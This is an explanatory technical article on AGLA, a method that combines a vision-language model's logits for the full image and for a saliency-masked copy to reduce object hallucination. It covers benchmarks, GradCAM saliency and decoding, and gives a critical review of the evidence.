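# Combining a model's scores on the full image and on a saliency-masked image to reduce visual hallucination: AGLA and related decoding methods

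## How vision-language models come to name things that are not in the image

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply; papers also call it an LVLM or MLLM. These models sometimes name or affirm an object that the image does not contain, which researchers call object hallucination. For example, a model may well answer Yes to "Is there a car in the image?" when the photograph shows only a road, a kerb and some shopfronts. AGLA, short for Assembly of Global and Local Attention, is a way to make this error less likely without retraining the model. It blacks out the parts of a copy of the photograph that seem to have little to do with the question, runs the model on both the original and the masked copy, and adds the two sets of scores before picking an answer. An, Tian and colleagues proposed AGLA in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations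 in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2025. Contrastive decoding, a rival family of methods, runs the model on a deliberately degraded image and subtracts the resulting scores from those for the original.

### From image patches to an answer

Most of the models in this literature join two initially separate networks, a vision encoder and a language model. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) breaks the process into four steps. The vision encoder cuts the image into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector. A connector converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for input words. In LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model used for many of AGLA's results, the connector is a small two-layer network that produces one "image token" per patch. In InstructBLIP, also from 2023, it is a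 larger network that condenses the patches into a fixed number of image tokens. The image tokens are placed before the question's tokens (words or pieces of words), and the language model then writes its answer one token at a time.

At each layer of the language model, attention gives each token a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it. The weights are positive, add up to one, and depend on how well the tokens' internal vectors match. Overlaying the image tokens' weights on the photograph produces an attention map, and AGLA's explanation of hallucination starts from these maps.

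At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits z into probabilities:

p(y) = exp(z_y / T) / Σ_w exp(z_w / T)

The sum runs over all tokens w, and T is the temperature, normally 1. If we consider only Yes and No, the formula reduces to p(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m / T)), where the margin m is the logit of Yes minus the logit of No. If the margin for the empty street is 0.4, the model gives Yes a probability of 60% at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 raises that to 69%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 55%.

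The answer the user sees still depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it answers Yes here every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so it gives the correct answer, No, in 40% of runs. Suppose the margin is −1 for a second photograph, also without a car. Greedy decoding then always gives the correct No, but sampling still gives a wrong Yes 27% of the time. The error rate under sampling therefore includes both questions where the model gives the wrong answer a higher score and unlucky draws on questions where it gives the right answer a higher score. Any method that widens correct margins will remove some of the unlucky draws, but so will switching to greedy decoding.

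*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes two compromises between these rules. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. The model repeats the procedure for every token in a caption, and each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so mentioning a car changes the context for the tokens that follow.

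### Counting the errors

The standard test is POPE, which Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. It asks "Is there a ... in the image?" about 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection labelled with 80 kinds of object. Each photograph gets three questions whose answer is Yes and three whose answer is No. The Yes questions are the same in all three settings of the test, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. In the random setting, they can be any objects missing from the photograph. In the popular setting, they are the missing objects that appear most often in the whole collection. In the adversarial setting, they are the missing objects that most often appear alongside what the photograph does show, such as a car when the photograph shows an empty street. An and colleagues use an extended set of 27,000 questions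 that adds images from two more collections, A-OKVQA and GQA.

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Precision is the share of its Yes answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the objects present in the images to which it answers Yes. Li and colleagues describe precision and recall differently, but their figures fit these usual definitions. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The yes-rate is the share of all answers that are Yes. With balanced questions, it equals recall divided by twice the precision, so it can easily be calculated for papers that omit it.

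| Model, adversarial setting | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 74.0% | 95.9% | 81.1% | 83.5% | 64.8% |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.7% | 86.0% | 88.6% | 88.3% | 47.4% |

The first row, from Li and colleagues, shows a model that answered Yes to every question and still earned an F1 of 66.7%. F1 ignores correct No answers, so it favors models that tend to answer Yes. The other two rows come from *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), which also checks POPE's answer key for errors.

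POPE's labels are often wrong or ambiguous. When two people relabelled all 500 photographs, they found that 9.3% of the questions marked Yes had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the questions marked No. The MSCOCO annotators had, for example, mistaken a scooter for a motorcycle and missed people in the background. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore have a recall of at most 90.7% on the original labels. InternVL2.5-26B scored 93.5%, so it must have received credit for answering Yes about some objects that are absent. After the labels were corrected and the ambiguous questions removed, that model fell from first place to tenth in average F1, while Ovis2-4B rose from third to first.

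Label errors in POPE matter more as models improve. *SpecLook* (2026) examines 234 answers that its system gave after a single look at the image and that are wrong under POPE's original labels. Under the RePOPE labels, 137 of them are correct, 41 are dropped as ambiguous, and only 56 are still wrong. A gain of one or two points on the original POPE is therefore hard to interpret, especially when the yes-rate also changes.

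For captions the usual measure is CHAIR, from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It comes in two forms:

CHAIR at object level = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR at sentence level = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

Their example is a photograph of a woman on a cell phone, which one system captioned as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The photograph has no bench, so one of the three objects is wrong. The object-level score is therefore 0.33, and the sentence-level score is 1. Lower is better on both, so a model can improve its scores by writing less. Li and colleagues found that changing the request from "a short caption" to "a brief description" raised the original LLaVA's sentence-level score from 32.7% to 62.7%, as its captions grew from an average length of 64 to 91.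 An and colleagues therefore report CHAIR alongside recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions.

The last measure is a subset of MME, a broad benchmark of yes/no questions, that covers existence, count, position and colour. Each image has two questions. A category's score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, for a maximum of 200. The second percentage penalises a model that answers Yes to both questions.

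### Suspected causes

The oldest explanation is the language prior, meaning that the model writes what usually comes next in text, whatever the image shows. Rohrbach and colleagues tested this on captioning systems that predate today's language models. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict words from the preceding words alone, then checked which model's predictions the captioners' mistakes resembled. For a plate of broccoli, one captioner wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork". A fork was among the language model's top predictions but not the image model's. Captioners that hallucinated more tended to make mistakes that resembled the language model's predictions. In modern systems, the language component is often much stronger than the vision component, as Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *Large Vision-Language Model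 Alignment and Misalignment*. In their example, a model calls a green tomato red because the text it learned from mostly describes ripe tomatoes.

A closely related cause is co-occurrence. Li and colleagues examined which objects four vision-language models hallucinated. Averaged over images, between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common of the 80 MSCOCO objects, compared with 12.5% if hallucinations were spread evenly. In photographs with a dining table, between 56% and 66% were among the ten objects that most often appear with one. These correlations do not show where in the model the association is stored. The language model could have learned it from text, or the system as a whole could have learned it from its training images.

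Another cause is weak use of image evidence, which covers at least two failures. The model may not see the object well enough. Zhang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 answered 39% of questions correctly when the answer was a small piece of writing in the image, against 51% when the writing was large. Supplying an enlarged crop of the right area raised accuracy on the small writing to 70%. Alternatively, the visual information may reach the language model but fail to determine the answer. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports an experiment on nine models in which replacing the internal states at every token position of one layer moved 60 to 84% of answers from what the image showed to what prior knowledge suggested. Replacing them at the text positions alone moved at most 2%. The deciding evidence was evidently present in those models and carried by the image tokens.

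In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for the components responsible for hallucination in five newer models, which still hallucinated on 12.6 to 15.9% of adversarial POPE questions. They added enough noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, restored one component at a time to its normal state, and measured how far the margin between the correct and incorrect answers recovered. One group of components mattered more when the model was right, and another mattered more when it hallucinated. Turning down the second group cut hallucination by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by no more than two points. This is causal evidence that the second group contributes to hallucination, and it holds across different architectures. On the hallucinated answers, the first group also pushed towards the wrong answer,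 which is harder to interpret. The method partly explains this result, because the normal state restored on those questions is one that led the model to a wrong Yes.

The causes call for different remedies. The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that deleting a prior, restoring lost evidence and redirecting attention should each fail in different cases. It also notes that a prior can be useful when the image is ambiguous. For example, a dark, blurred shape at the side of a road is usually a car.

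### AGLA's diagnosis: attention deficiency

An and colleagues attribute hallucinated objects to how the model attends to the image. They plotted where a vision-language model attends while it answers questions about different objects, some present and some absent, and found that the maps looked much alike whatever the question. They call this "attention deficiency", meaning that the model attends mostly to general features of the scene and misses the local features needed to answer the question. A model shown a road can then report a car because it overlooks the local details that would show there isn't one.

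The second piece of evidence is the drop in scores on POPE's adversarial questions. With ordinary sampling, LLaVA-1.5's F1 falls from 82.3% in the random setting to 79.3% in the popular setting and 76.3% in the adversarial setting. Recall stays at about 77% because the Yes questions are the same in all three settings, so the whole decline comes from extra false Yes answers about plausible objects. This is consistent with attention deficiency, but equally consistent with the language prior and co-occurrence, which both predict that a model will invent plausible objects. The attention maps show a pattern that accompanies hallucination, but neither observation tests whether attention deficiency causes it.

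Visual attention sinks might also explain why the maps look alike. These are a few image tokens, mostly in the background, that draw heavy attention whatever the text. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites AGLA's observation and attributes it to these sinks. Blocking attention to them barely changed the model's performance, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens hurt it badly. The most conspicuous part of the map may therefore have little influence on the answer. Zhang and colleagues corrected for such tokens by dividing the attention for each question by the attention for a generic request to describe the image. The corrected attention did depend on the question, and in most layers it concentrated on the correct region about as strongly when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. Their questions were about writing that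 was in the image, so this result may not apply to a question about an absent car, which has no correct region.

Experiments that redistribute attention come closer to a causal test, but their results conflict. Kang and colleagues moved attention from the sinks to the other image tokens in selected parts of LLaVA-1.5, and accuracy on POPE rose from 84.8% to 85.9%. When they moved it to the text tokens instead, accuracy fell to 70.0%. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) took attention from the system tokens, which come before the image, in the last eight layers of the same model. On five of their six main benchmarks, the model's tendency to say Yes shrank most when the attention went to the text, and less when it went to the image. Both results may hold, since the two teams changed different layers and used different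 tests, but together they suggest that too little attention to the image is not the whole problem.

AGLA could help even if its diagnosis of faulty attention is wrong, because blacking out the road also removes the cue that suggested a car.

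## Building the masked image from a saliency map

AGLA uses a saliency map to determine which parts of the image to black out. The map scores each part of an image by how much it matters to some output. AGLA makes the map by applying GradCAM, a 2016 technique for explaining image classifiers, to a matching model, a separate network that scores how well a text fits an image. The vision-language model that answers the question is not used to make the map.

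### The original GradCAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted to find which regions of an image raise a network's score for a given class, such as "dog". They worked with convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps. Each feature map is a coarse grid (14 by 14 in the networks VGG and AlexNet) with high values where the image contains some pattern, perhaps a snout. GradCAM first calculates how much each feature map matters to the class score y:

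α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i,j)

A_k(i,j) is the value of feature map k at row i and column j, and Z is the number of positions in the grid. The gradient ∂y/∂A_k(i,j) measures how fast the class score rises when that one value rises slightly, so α_k is the average over the whole grid. GradCAM then adds up the feature maps with these weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

L(i,j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i,j))

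Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A position where their values are 2 and 1 gets a saliency of 0.8. A position where they are 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which becomes 0. Negative totals usually belong to another class, such as a cat sitting next to the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps that kept them sometimes highlighted more than the target class.

An older way to get such a map is to cover each part of the image in turn and measure how far the score drops. GradCAM produces very similar maps with one forward pass and a partial backward pass, but its maps are coarse. When Selvaraju and colleagues used them to draw a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs, the result was wrong for 56.5% of the photographs, including the 30.4% that the network had misclassified.

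The score y can be a class score or any other output with a gradient, such as the score for a word in a caption, so the technique can also be used on a matching model.

### From classifiers to image-text matching

AGLA's matching model is BLIP-ITM (image-text matching), from Salesforce's BLIP family. One part turns the image's patches into vectors, and another processes the text. Cross-attention layers give each text token a weighted average of information from the patches. The model then outputs a match score. Salesforce's demonstration program *image text match* applies a softmax to the model's two outputs, "no match" and "match", to express the score as a probability.

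Salesforce had already published GradCAM visualisations for ALBEF, a 2021 image-text model. The formula that AGLA uses appears in *Plug-and-Play VQA* (Tiong, Li and colleagues, 2022). *Plug-and-Play VQA* uses a language model trained only on text to answer questions about photographs. For each question, the system scores every image patch for relevance, samples 20 patches with probability proportional to their scores, and has BLIP write a caption from those patches alone. It repeats the sampling and captioning until it has 100 captions, and the language model answers from them.

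The relevance scores start from the cross-attention weights. In An and colleagues' notation, these are

C = softmax(X W_T W_Vᵀ Yᵀ / √D)

X holds the vectors of the prompt's tokens and Y those of the image patches. W_T and W_V are learned matrices that make the two comparable, and D is the length of a token vector. The entry C_ij is the attention that token i pays to patch j. A layer has several attention heads, H in all, each with its own matrix C. The relevance of patch j to the whole prompt is

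cor(j) = (1/H) Σ_i Σ_h max(0, ∂sim/∂C_ij(h)) · C_ij(h)

where sim is the match score between the image and the prompt. For every head and token, the formula multiplies the attention weight by its gradient, counting negative gradients as zero. It then sums over the tokens and averages over the heads.

Tiong and colleagues argue that attention weights alone would be a poor guide because attention heads are highly redundant, and a network can often lose many of them with little harm. Multiplying the weights by the gradient keeps only the attention that would raise the match score if increased. On VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, their system scored 62.1% with captions written from patches chosen by relevance, 58.4% with captions from patches drawn uniformly at random, and 58.6% with captions from the whole image. On GQA, the scores were 42.3%, 40.4% and 39.8%, respectively.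 The map evidently identified patches that helped to answer the question.

### A worked example with four patches

Suppose the street from the earlier example also has a bicycle, and the question is "Is there a bicycle in the image?" To keep the arithmetic short, the image has four patches, the matching model has one attention head, and only two of the prompt's tokens count. All the numbers are invented.

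| Patch | Attention from "bicycle" | Gradient | Attention from "image" | Gradient | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Shopfront | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Kerb | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Road | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The bicycle patch gets 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.31. For the road, the negative gradient counts as zero, which leaves 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. If a second head gave the road 0.10 and the other patches the same scores as before, the road's average would rise to 0.06 and the kerb would come last. Words that don't name an object in the picture also contribute, and most of the shopfront's relevance comes from one of them, "image".

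AGLA then blacks out the sim/2 share of pixels with the lowest relevance by setting their red, green and blue values to 0. With a match score of 0.8, that is 40% of the image, which covers the whole road patch (25%) and three fifths of the kerb patch (15%). In practice the masked area doesn't follow the patch edges this exactly, because a map with one score per patch has to be enlarged to the size of the photograph before it can rank pixels.

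The masked image has the same dimensions as the original. LLaVA-1.5 still turns the black patches into image tokens, and the bicycle takes up no more tokens than before. Masking therefore doesn't help the model recognize an object that is too small for the vision encoder to make out. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy on small text by using enlarged crops.

### The adaptive masking ratio

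AGLA masks at most half of the image because the match score is at most 1, and it masks almost nothing when the score is near 0. An and colleagues reason that a high score means the image is highly relevant to the prompt, so AGLA can safely mask more of the less relevant regions.

The size of the mask depends heavily on the absolute value of the score, but the paper doesn't specify which score it uses beyond calling it "an overall similarity score". BLIP can produce both a match probability and a cosine similarity between one vector for the whole image and one for the whole text. A good match could have a probability close to 1, in which case AGLA would mask almost half of the image. Cosine similarities are usually well below 1 and would lead to much smaller masks.

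The other reason is that BLIP learned from images paired with captions, and "Is there a car in the image?" is not a caption, so the question could get a middling score whether or not the photograph shows a car. Tiong and colleagues also gave the matching model questions, but they used only the relative relevance of the patches, so their good results support the map but are little evidence about the ratio.

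The evidence for the adaptive ratio is one comparison on the MSCOCO part of POPE, in the popular setting. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 84.83% with a fixed ratio and 86.12% with the adaptive one. An and colleagues do not give the value of the fixed ratio. A badly chosen value, such as one that removed half of every image, would do worse than almost any alternative, so it is hard to attribute the 1.3-point difference to adaptation itself.

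### What happens when the object is absent

On POPE, a model can hallucinate only when the question is about an absent object. The relevance formula still produces a map for these questions, because some patches always raise the match score more than others. An and colleagues give two examples in their appendix where the map highlights areas of background, and they conclude that the mask can then remove the objects that might have suggested the absent one.

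That works if the misleading cue is an object. If the question is about a cup and the photograph shows a table laid for dinner, a saliency map that gives more weight to the wall behind will tend to hide the plates and forks. But on the empty street, the cue for a car is the road, which is part of the background. The mask could keep the road visible and black out the shopfronts, and the masked image would then suggest a car at least as strongly as the original. So whether AGLA removes the cue depends on the scene, and two examples are too few to show how often it does.

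AGLA's formula also sets negative gradients to zero, which discards some information that would be useful here. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* uses negative gradients on individual words as a sign that the image does not support them, and reports that this finds mismatched objects and attributes that existing methods tend to miss. (CLIP is an earlier matching model, which compares one vector for the image with one for the text.) Without negative gradients, if the word "car" fits nothing in the photograph, AGLA builds the map from whatever weak positive support is left.

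When an object is absent from the image, AGLA masks more of the image as the matching model's score for that object rises. Suppose a photograph contains no car. If the matching model correctly gives "car" a low score of 0.1, AGLA masks 5% of the photograph. If it wrongly gives a score of 0.6, AGLA masks 30% and keeps the parts that look most like evidence for a car.

This makes one of AGLA's results puzzling. In the popular setting on MSCOCO, An and colleagues' precision and recall figures imply that LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered Yes to 9.1% of the questions about absent objects under ordinary sampling, and to 4.6% with AGLA. If the match scores for those questions were close to zero, the masks hid almost nothing, and the improvement must have come largely from adding a near-copy of the original scores, which makes sampling more likely to pick the top-scoring answer. If the match scores were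 well above zero, the masks could have contributed to the improvement, but then the match score is a weak indicator of whether the object is present. A histogram of the match scores for present and absent objects would show which explanation is right.

A caption request such as "Please describe this image in detail" names no object, yet in An and colleagues' example the map still highlights the animals and a table. They attribute this to BLIP's training on caption generation. The mask depends on the prompt alone, so it stays fixed while the model writes. AGLA therefore does not check the image for each new object the model is about to mention, such as a backpack in the fourth sentence.

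An and colleagues offer evidence that the masked view changes how LLaVA-1.5 attends to the image. They base their diagnosis on the similarity between the model's attention for present and absent objects, and this similarity disappeared on the masked views. But different questions produce different masks, so the masked views being compared are different images, and attention would probably have differed even if the masks had been useless.

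### The masking ablation

The most informative experiment on the mask is an ablation in which An and colleagues changed one part of AGLA at a time. All its results are for LLaVA-1.5 on the MSCOCO part of POPE in the popular setting.

| Variant | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| AGLA, masking single pixels | 86.12% | 84.71% |
| Masking whole patches | 85.77% | 84.05% |
| Soft masking | 85.51% | 83.93% |
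| Masking the encoder's features | 85.27% | 83.73% |
| Fixed masking ratio | 84.83% | 82.94% |
| Masking random pixels | 83.56% | 82.40% |
| Masked view alone | 83.53% | 82.14% |
| Ordinary sampling, original image | 81.88% | 80.06% |

Soft masking multiplies each pixel by its saliency instead of either keeping it or blacking it out. An and colleagues suggest that it does worse because saliency varies so much that important regions go dim. Feature masking blanks vectors that come out of the vision encoder. By then, attention inside the encoder has already mixed information between patches, so the vectors for the shopfronts still contain some trace of the road.

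These differences are too small to conclude much from the order of the top four rows. This part of POPE has 3,000 questions, so the 0.35-point difference between masking pixels and masking patches amounts to about ten answers.

The gap between AGLA and random masking is larger, and it matters more because it bears on whether the saliency map is needed at all. AGLA gains 4.24 points over ordinary sampling, and random masking gains 1.68, or 40% of that. The other 60% may not all come from knowing what to mask, because the two kinds of mask also differ in texture. Random masking scatters black dots over the whole photograph, including the object being asked about, whereas AGLA blacks out connected regions and leaves the rest intact. A better control would use masks of the same shape in the wrong place, for instance by taking the map from a question about another photograph. Tiong and colleagues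 came closer to this with their uniformly drawn patches, over which the map added 3.7 points on VQAv2, though their system works quite differently.

Using the masked image alone gives 83.53% accuracy, 1.65 points higher than using the original image alone. This is the best evidence that the mask itself helps, since this variant does not add two sets of scores. However, it is unclear whether the variant kept AGLA's filter against improbable tokens, which would prevent some sampling errors by itself. Accuracy is another 2.6 points higher when the original image is also used, which shows that the mask removes some things the model needs.

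AGLA does not seem to need a large matching model. In a separate comparison on POPE, An and colleagues report an F1 score of 84.11% with a 120-million-parameter matching model, compared with 84.58% for the standard version.

### Whether the saliency map can be trusted

A saliency map can look convincing and still have little to do with the network it is meant to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the map changed. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method produces the same map for the normally trained network and the altered one, it cannot be describing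 what the network has learned.

GradCAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which give sharper pictures, failed because their maps hardly changed, no matter how much of the network was randomized. But when Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by structural similarity, which measures how alike two pictures look, GradCAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

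*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of such tests depend on the images used. On artificial tasks where each image had several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed as well. The paper also points out the more basic difficulty that nobody knows the correct saliency map for a network.

Both studies are about image classifiers. The evidence on models that combine images and text is more mixed. According to *gScoreCAM* (2022), standard saliency methods often give noisy maps for versions of CLIP built on convolutional networks, perhaps because single neurons in CLIP respond to many different things, including writing in the image. BLIP-ITM may do better because, unlike CLIP, it has cross-attention between words and patches. The results of Tiong and colleagues suggest that BLIP-ITM's maps are at least useful.

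More recently, *SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, 2026) used GradCAM to correct a vision-language model while it writes a caption. At each punctuation mark or conjunction, the method compares the model's attention with a GradCAM map for the objects just mentioned. It sharpens the attention if the two overlap and spreads it out if they don't. Hallucinated objects appeared in 21.3% of LLaVA-1.5's captions with GradCAM and 47.4% without it. This difference may overstate the benefit of gradient-based maps, because the crude rule that replaced GradCAM may have done harm of its own. The version with that rule chose how to adjust attention from the size of the attended area, and it did worse than all six rival methods in the main comparison.

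Faithfulness is only part of what matters for AGLA, because even a perfectly faithful map shows the patches that drive BLIP-ITM's score, which may not be the patches LLaVA-1.5 needs. For example, a model might need to see a bin as well to recognise a bicycle half hidden behind it. But a map that explains BLIP-ITM badly would still work for AGLA if it reliably kept the object visible.

### Black regions as unfamiliar input

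Photographs rarely contain large, perfectly black areas with ragged edges, so the masked image is unlike most of the images a vision encoder was trained on. The model could mistake a black region for a dark object or a night scene. Plug-and-Play VQA avoids this problem because its captioning model receives only the patches the system keeps.

On yes/no questions the harm seems limited, since LLaVA-1.5 did better on the masked view alone than on the original. Fill colour also made little difference in a method that subtracts the masked view's scores, which is some indirect evidence that the harm is small. These results provide little evidence about captions, because a caption has to describe the whole scene, including the black areas, and the ablation covers only POPE.

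### How much the matching model decides

BLIP-ITM could in principle answer POPE's questions on its own, by scoring how well the photograph matches a text such as "a photo of a car" and counting a score above some threshold as a Yes. If this did better than LLaVA-1.5, AGLA's gain might come from BLIP-ITM's information about which objects are present. The mask could pass on this information through both the saliency map, which determines which parts of the image stay visible, and the match score, which determines how much is blacked out.

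An and colleagues report no such baseline, although AGLA computes a match score for every question anyway. They compare AGLA with other decoding methods that do not use a second vision model, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of masking from the benefit of an extra model. A simple combination would also be a useful baseline, such as adding a multiple of BLIP-ITM's score to the margin between Yes and No. If that matched AGLA, the masked image would be a needlessly compute-heavy way to use BLIP-ITM.

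According to Tiong and colleagues, the original BLIP-ITM was fine-tuned on the 2017 training split of the MSCOCO captions, which overlaps with the images in two of their test sets, so they retrained it on the 2014 split. In their code repository, An and colleagues tell users to download the 2014 validation images for POPE, and most of those images are in the 2017 training split. If AGLA uses the public version of BLIP-ITM, that model has probably trained on many of the test photographs together with captions naming the objects in them.

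It is unclear how much the leak matters. GQA's photographs overlap less with MSCOCO, yet LLaVA-1.5 gained 5.5 points on GQA in the popular setting, compared with 4.2 on MSCOCO. This is some evidence against the leak as the main explanation, but it may still have contributed to the gains on MSCOCO, where the masking ablation took place.

### The circularity objection

Chen, Liu and Qiu (2026), in *Mask What Matters*, object that AGLA relies on signals that depend on the prompt and the model, and "can risk circularity when biased attention guides the masking intended to correct it". Their method computes saliency with DINO, a vision network trained without text, so an image's mask is the same for every question.

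Taken literally, the objection doesn't apply to AGLA, because AGLA is meant to correct LLaVA-1.5's attention and builds its mask from BLIP-ITM's. It applies better to SAGE, because Shukla and Kira compute their map from the captioning model's own scores for the words it has just written. If that model has learned to associate roads with cars, its gradient map for "car" may well highlight the road.

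But separate models can still make the same mistakes. Both learned from large collections of images with text, in which cars and roads often appear together. *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See* (2025) reports that the original CLIP tended to pick captions that added objects not in the image. LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder is a version of CLIP. The paper does not establish that BLIP-ITM has the same tendency, but it shows that a model trained to match images with text can still favor hallucinated objects. If BLIP-ITM does too, AGLA will fail where it is most needed. On the empty street, BLIP-ITM would give "car" a high score, and the mask would remove everything except the road.

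Biases that BLIP-ITM shares with the vision-language model should do the most damage in POPE's adversarial setting, which asks about plausible objects that are absent from the image. In An and colleagues' detailed results, AGLA raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by an average of 5.1 points over the three image collections in both the random and the adversarial settings. For InstructBLIP, the average gain was 6.9 points in the random setting and 4.9 in the adversarial setting, and it was smaller in the adversarial setting for each collection. InstructBLIP is descended from BLIP, so it would be expected to share more of BLIP-ITM's mistakes. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers two models and the gains also include the effect of more decisive sampling, which cannot correct the answer when the model already prefers the wrong one. Comparing BLIP-ITM's errors with those of each vision-language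 model, question by question, would be a much better test.

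## Adding the two sets of scores and filtering the candidates

After adding the logits for the original and masked images, AGLA discards every token that had a low probability given the original image alone. On many yes/no questions, this filter leaves only one answer, so the masked image cannot affect the result.

### One decoding step

To write one token of the answer, AGLA goes through six steps:

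1. Run the model on the original image, the prompt and the answer so far. This gives a logit z_orig(y) for every token y.
2. Run the model on the masked image with the same prompt and the same answer so far. This gives a logit z_mask(y).
3. Add the two: s(y) = z_orig(y) + α · z_mask(y).
4. Turn the original image's logits into probabilities p_orig(y), and keep only the tokens with p_orig(y) ≥ β · max_w p_orig(w).
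5. Apply the softmax to s over the remaining tokens and draw one of them at random.
6. Append that token to the answer and start again, unless it ends the answer.

Step 3 is additive fusion, and step 4 is the plausibility constraint. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) write the constraint in terms of logits, so that a token survives if its logit is within −ln β of the highest one. An and colleagues set α to 2 and β to 0.5 in all their experiments except InstructBLIP on MME, where they set both to 0.1. With β at 0.5, a surviving token's logit can be at most 0.69 below the highest.

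Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, because the constants that separate logits from log-probabilities cancel in the softmax. Before the filter, AGLA's distribution is therefore

p(y) ∝ p_orig(y) · p_mask(y)^α

Adding the logits this way gives a weighted "product of experts", in which a token does well only if both distributions give it a reasonable probability. When α is 2, the sum is three times a weighted average, (1/3) z_orig + (2/3) z_mask, so the masked view has two thirds of the total weight. Multiplying logits by three has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 1/3. AGLA therefore favors the most likely tokens much more strongly than the average alone would, and this sharpening would happen even if the mask were useless.

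### Where the filter comes from

The filter comes from *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a text-only method designed to produce less repetitive text than greedy decoding and more coherent text than sampling. It subtracts each token's log-probability under a small language model from its log-probability under a large one, because small models are more prone to repetition and incoherence.

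Subtracting a small model's scores from a large model's can, on its own, give nonsense tokens high scores. In one example from Li, Holtzman and colleagues, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of about three in a billion under the large model, but it got the highest score because its probability under the small model was even lower. Subtraction can also penalize obvious choices. Both models gave "orn" a probability of nearly 99% after "unic", so the difference was close to zero and worse continuations scored higher. The researchers therefore kept only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model. If only one token remains, the small model has no effect, which is what they intended for easy decisions.

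Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the filter to vision-language models in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. Their method, VCD, subtracts the logits for a noisy copy of the image from those for the original. They kept the threshold of 0.1 and noted that when the model is confident, often only one token passes the filter. An and colleagues based AGLA's decoding code on VCD's.

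The filter matters less when the scores are added. "Orn" would still rank first, since both distributions favor it, and "NetMessage" would still not be chosen even if the masked view gave it 99%. But the masked view has double weight, so it can override the original image. Suppose the original image gives Yes 99% and the masked image, in which a black patch hides the object, gives No 99%. Without a filter, the sum would give No 99%. The filter prevents this, but such cases seem to be rare on POPE. When An and colleagues removed the filter, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the MSCOCO questions in the popular setting fell from 86.12% to 85.66%, or about 14 questions in 3,000.

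### Worked yes/no cases

If only Yes and No have any probability in the earlier question about a car, the odds of Yes are its probability divided by that of No. When α is 2, AGLA multiplies the odds from the full image by the square of the odds from the masked image.

Suppose the model gives Yes a probability of 0.40 on the original image and 0.60 on the masked image. The odds of Yes are 2/3 and 3/2, and 2/3 × (3/2)² = 3/2, so Yes ends up at 0.60 and replaces No as the preferred answer. The filter has no effect, since the cutoff is 0.30, half of No's probability on the original image, and Yes started at 0.40.

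Now suppose both images give Yes a probability of 0.40. The odds of Yes become (2/3)³ = 8/27, and its probability falls to 0.23. The masked image adds no information here, and sampling the original distribution at a temperature of 1/3 would give the same result.

Finally, suppose the original image gives Yes a probability of 0.30 and No 0.70. The cutoff is half of 0.70, or 0.35, so the filter removes Yes. AGLA then always answers No, whatever scores the masked image produces.

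| Yes, original image | Yes, masked image | Yes, sum without filter | Yes, AGLA with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
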